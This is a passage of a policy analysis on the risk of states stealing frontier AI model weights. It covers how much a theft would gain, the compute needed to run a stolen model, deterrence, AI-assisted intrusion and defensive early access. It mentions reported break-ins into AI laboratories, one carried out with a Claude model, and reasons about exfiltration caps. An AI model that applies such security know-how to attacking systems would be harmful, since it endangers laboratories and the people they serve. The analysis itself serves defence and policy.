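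Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a second substitute. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot AI's claim that its latest model, Kimi K3, trails the best American models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A state that wants a good programming assistant has little need to steal one. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and in the autumn 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model to match it only "within months". Chinese models may therefore lag somewhat further behind in hacking than they do on average, which would make Mythos harder to replace.

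If Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, stealing a newly released American model would gain China at most that much time. If the thief needed 185 days to copy the model under a strict cap, only about two weeks of that gain would remain. Stealing an unreleased model would gain more time. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal systems more powerful than their public ones, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

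A state could do a lot of damage with a stolen hacking model in a few months. An Anthropic executive told British MPs in October that Mythos finds "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A state could collect these flaws and use them long after the model became outdated. But defenders are using Mythos to find the same flaws, and each one they fix makes the stolen model less useful. Its value to a hacker is probably very high at first and then falls quickly.

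The computing power needed to run a stolen model also depends on what the thief wants it for. Serving it to hundreds of millions of people would take an enormous number of chips and probably expose the theft, but a hacking unit needs far fewer. At the rate Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed for a model of 671 billion parameters, 72 processors handle 720,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,200 AI agents using 100 tokens a second each. Mythos may be much larger, but even ten times as many processors would be a small purchase for a state. In 2025 four Chinese engineers rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia for a single training project.

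Past breaches drew little retaliation, so fear of it may not deter a state much. The Obama administration announced no sanctions over the OPM breach. The Biden administration imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats in response to SolarWinds and other Russian operations, a modest response given that the SolarWinds operation alone breached at least nine federal agencies.

Washington can now make a stronger threat against China by threatening to tighten export rules. That would hurt, because about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. But the threat deters China only if the rules would otherwise stay as they are. In November 2026 the Trump administration said it would go ahead with a rule requiring overseas data centres to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.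 If China expects such restrictions anyway, it has less to lose by stealing.

Withholding a model also changes what a state can gain by stealing it. In September, Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats while describing the risks AI poses to the party's hold on power. A government that sees a model as a threat may want a copy to prepare its defences, and may accept some punishment to get one.

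Distillation and open weights are good reasons to doubt that China would make stealing an ordinary public model its top priority. But they are poor substitutes for a model like Mythos, and the computing power is affordable. The remaining obstacles, the model's short useful life and the risk of retaliation, would not reliably deter a state. A laboratory should therefore assume a much higher π for the models it withholds than for those it sells.

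### AI-assisted attacks

The best-known agency breaches took place between 2012 and 2024, before AI models could carry out much of an intrusion. Attackers now use AI to find software flaws, write malware, research their targets and deceive staff, according to Google Cloud. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that Google also said in September 2026 that some attackers had built systems that do large parts of an intrusion with less human involvement.

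Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, showed in 2026 that the models' hacking abilities were growing faster than the trend the institute had found earlier.

AI also lets states put serious effort into more targets. RAND measures an operation partly by its staffing, and a standard operation by a leading state takes about 100 people. If AI did half the work, a country that now runs 100 such operations a year could run 200 with the same staff, or put twice as much effort into each. A laboratory that is only tenth on a state's list of targets would then face attacks once reserved for the first few. Every agency on the list would face them too, which narrows the difference between the two kinds of target.

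AI helps attackers with some of the four steps of a theft more than others. It speeds up entry and the search for valuable files, which depend on skilled labour. It cannot send a 2 TB file over a 10 Mbit/s connection any faster, or do the in-person work of befriending an engineer. Controls on outgoing data should therefore keep more of their value than defences that rely on attackers lacking skilled people.

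### Early access for defence

Laboratories can use their best models to search their own code for flaws before anyone else has access to those models. Agencies had nothing comparable in 2015. If a laboratory finds and fixes its flaws before attackers have an equally good model, better AI could make it safer.

So far, early access to their own models has not been enough to keep intruders out of the laboratories. Hacktron's researchers used a Claude model to break into OpenAI, although OpenAI had strong models of its own. Cathedral got into Anthropic months after Anthropic announced Mythos. These are only two cases, and the laboratories may have fixed thousands of other flaws that nobody will hear about.

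Early access helps a laboratory least against flaws in other companies' software, which it often cannot fix itself. Both break-ins began with such flaws. The laboratory's lead over attackers is also shorter than the gap between American and Chinese models, because attackers can use publicly sold American models, within the limits of their safeguards.

Finding flaws is also faster than fixing them. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month in a company's systems and engineers fix 800, the company has a list of 1,200 unfixed flaws after six months. Attackers would want that list too. At 10 KB per flaw it would take up 12 MB, so a cap on outgoing data that protects the model's weights would do almost nothing to protect the list. A state that mainly wants to break into other people's systems might prefer the flaws that Mythos has already found to the model itself.
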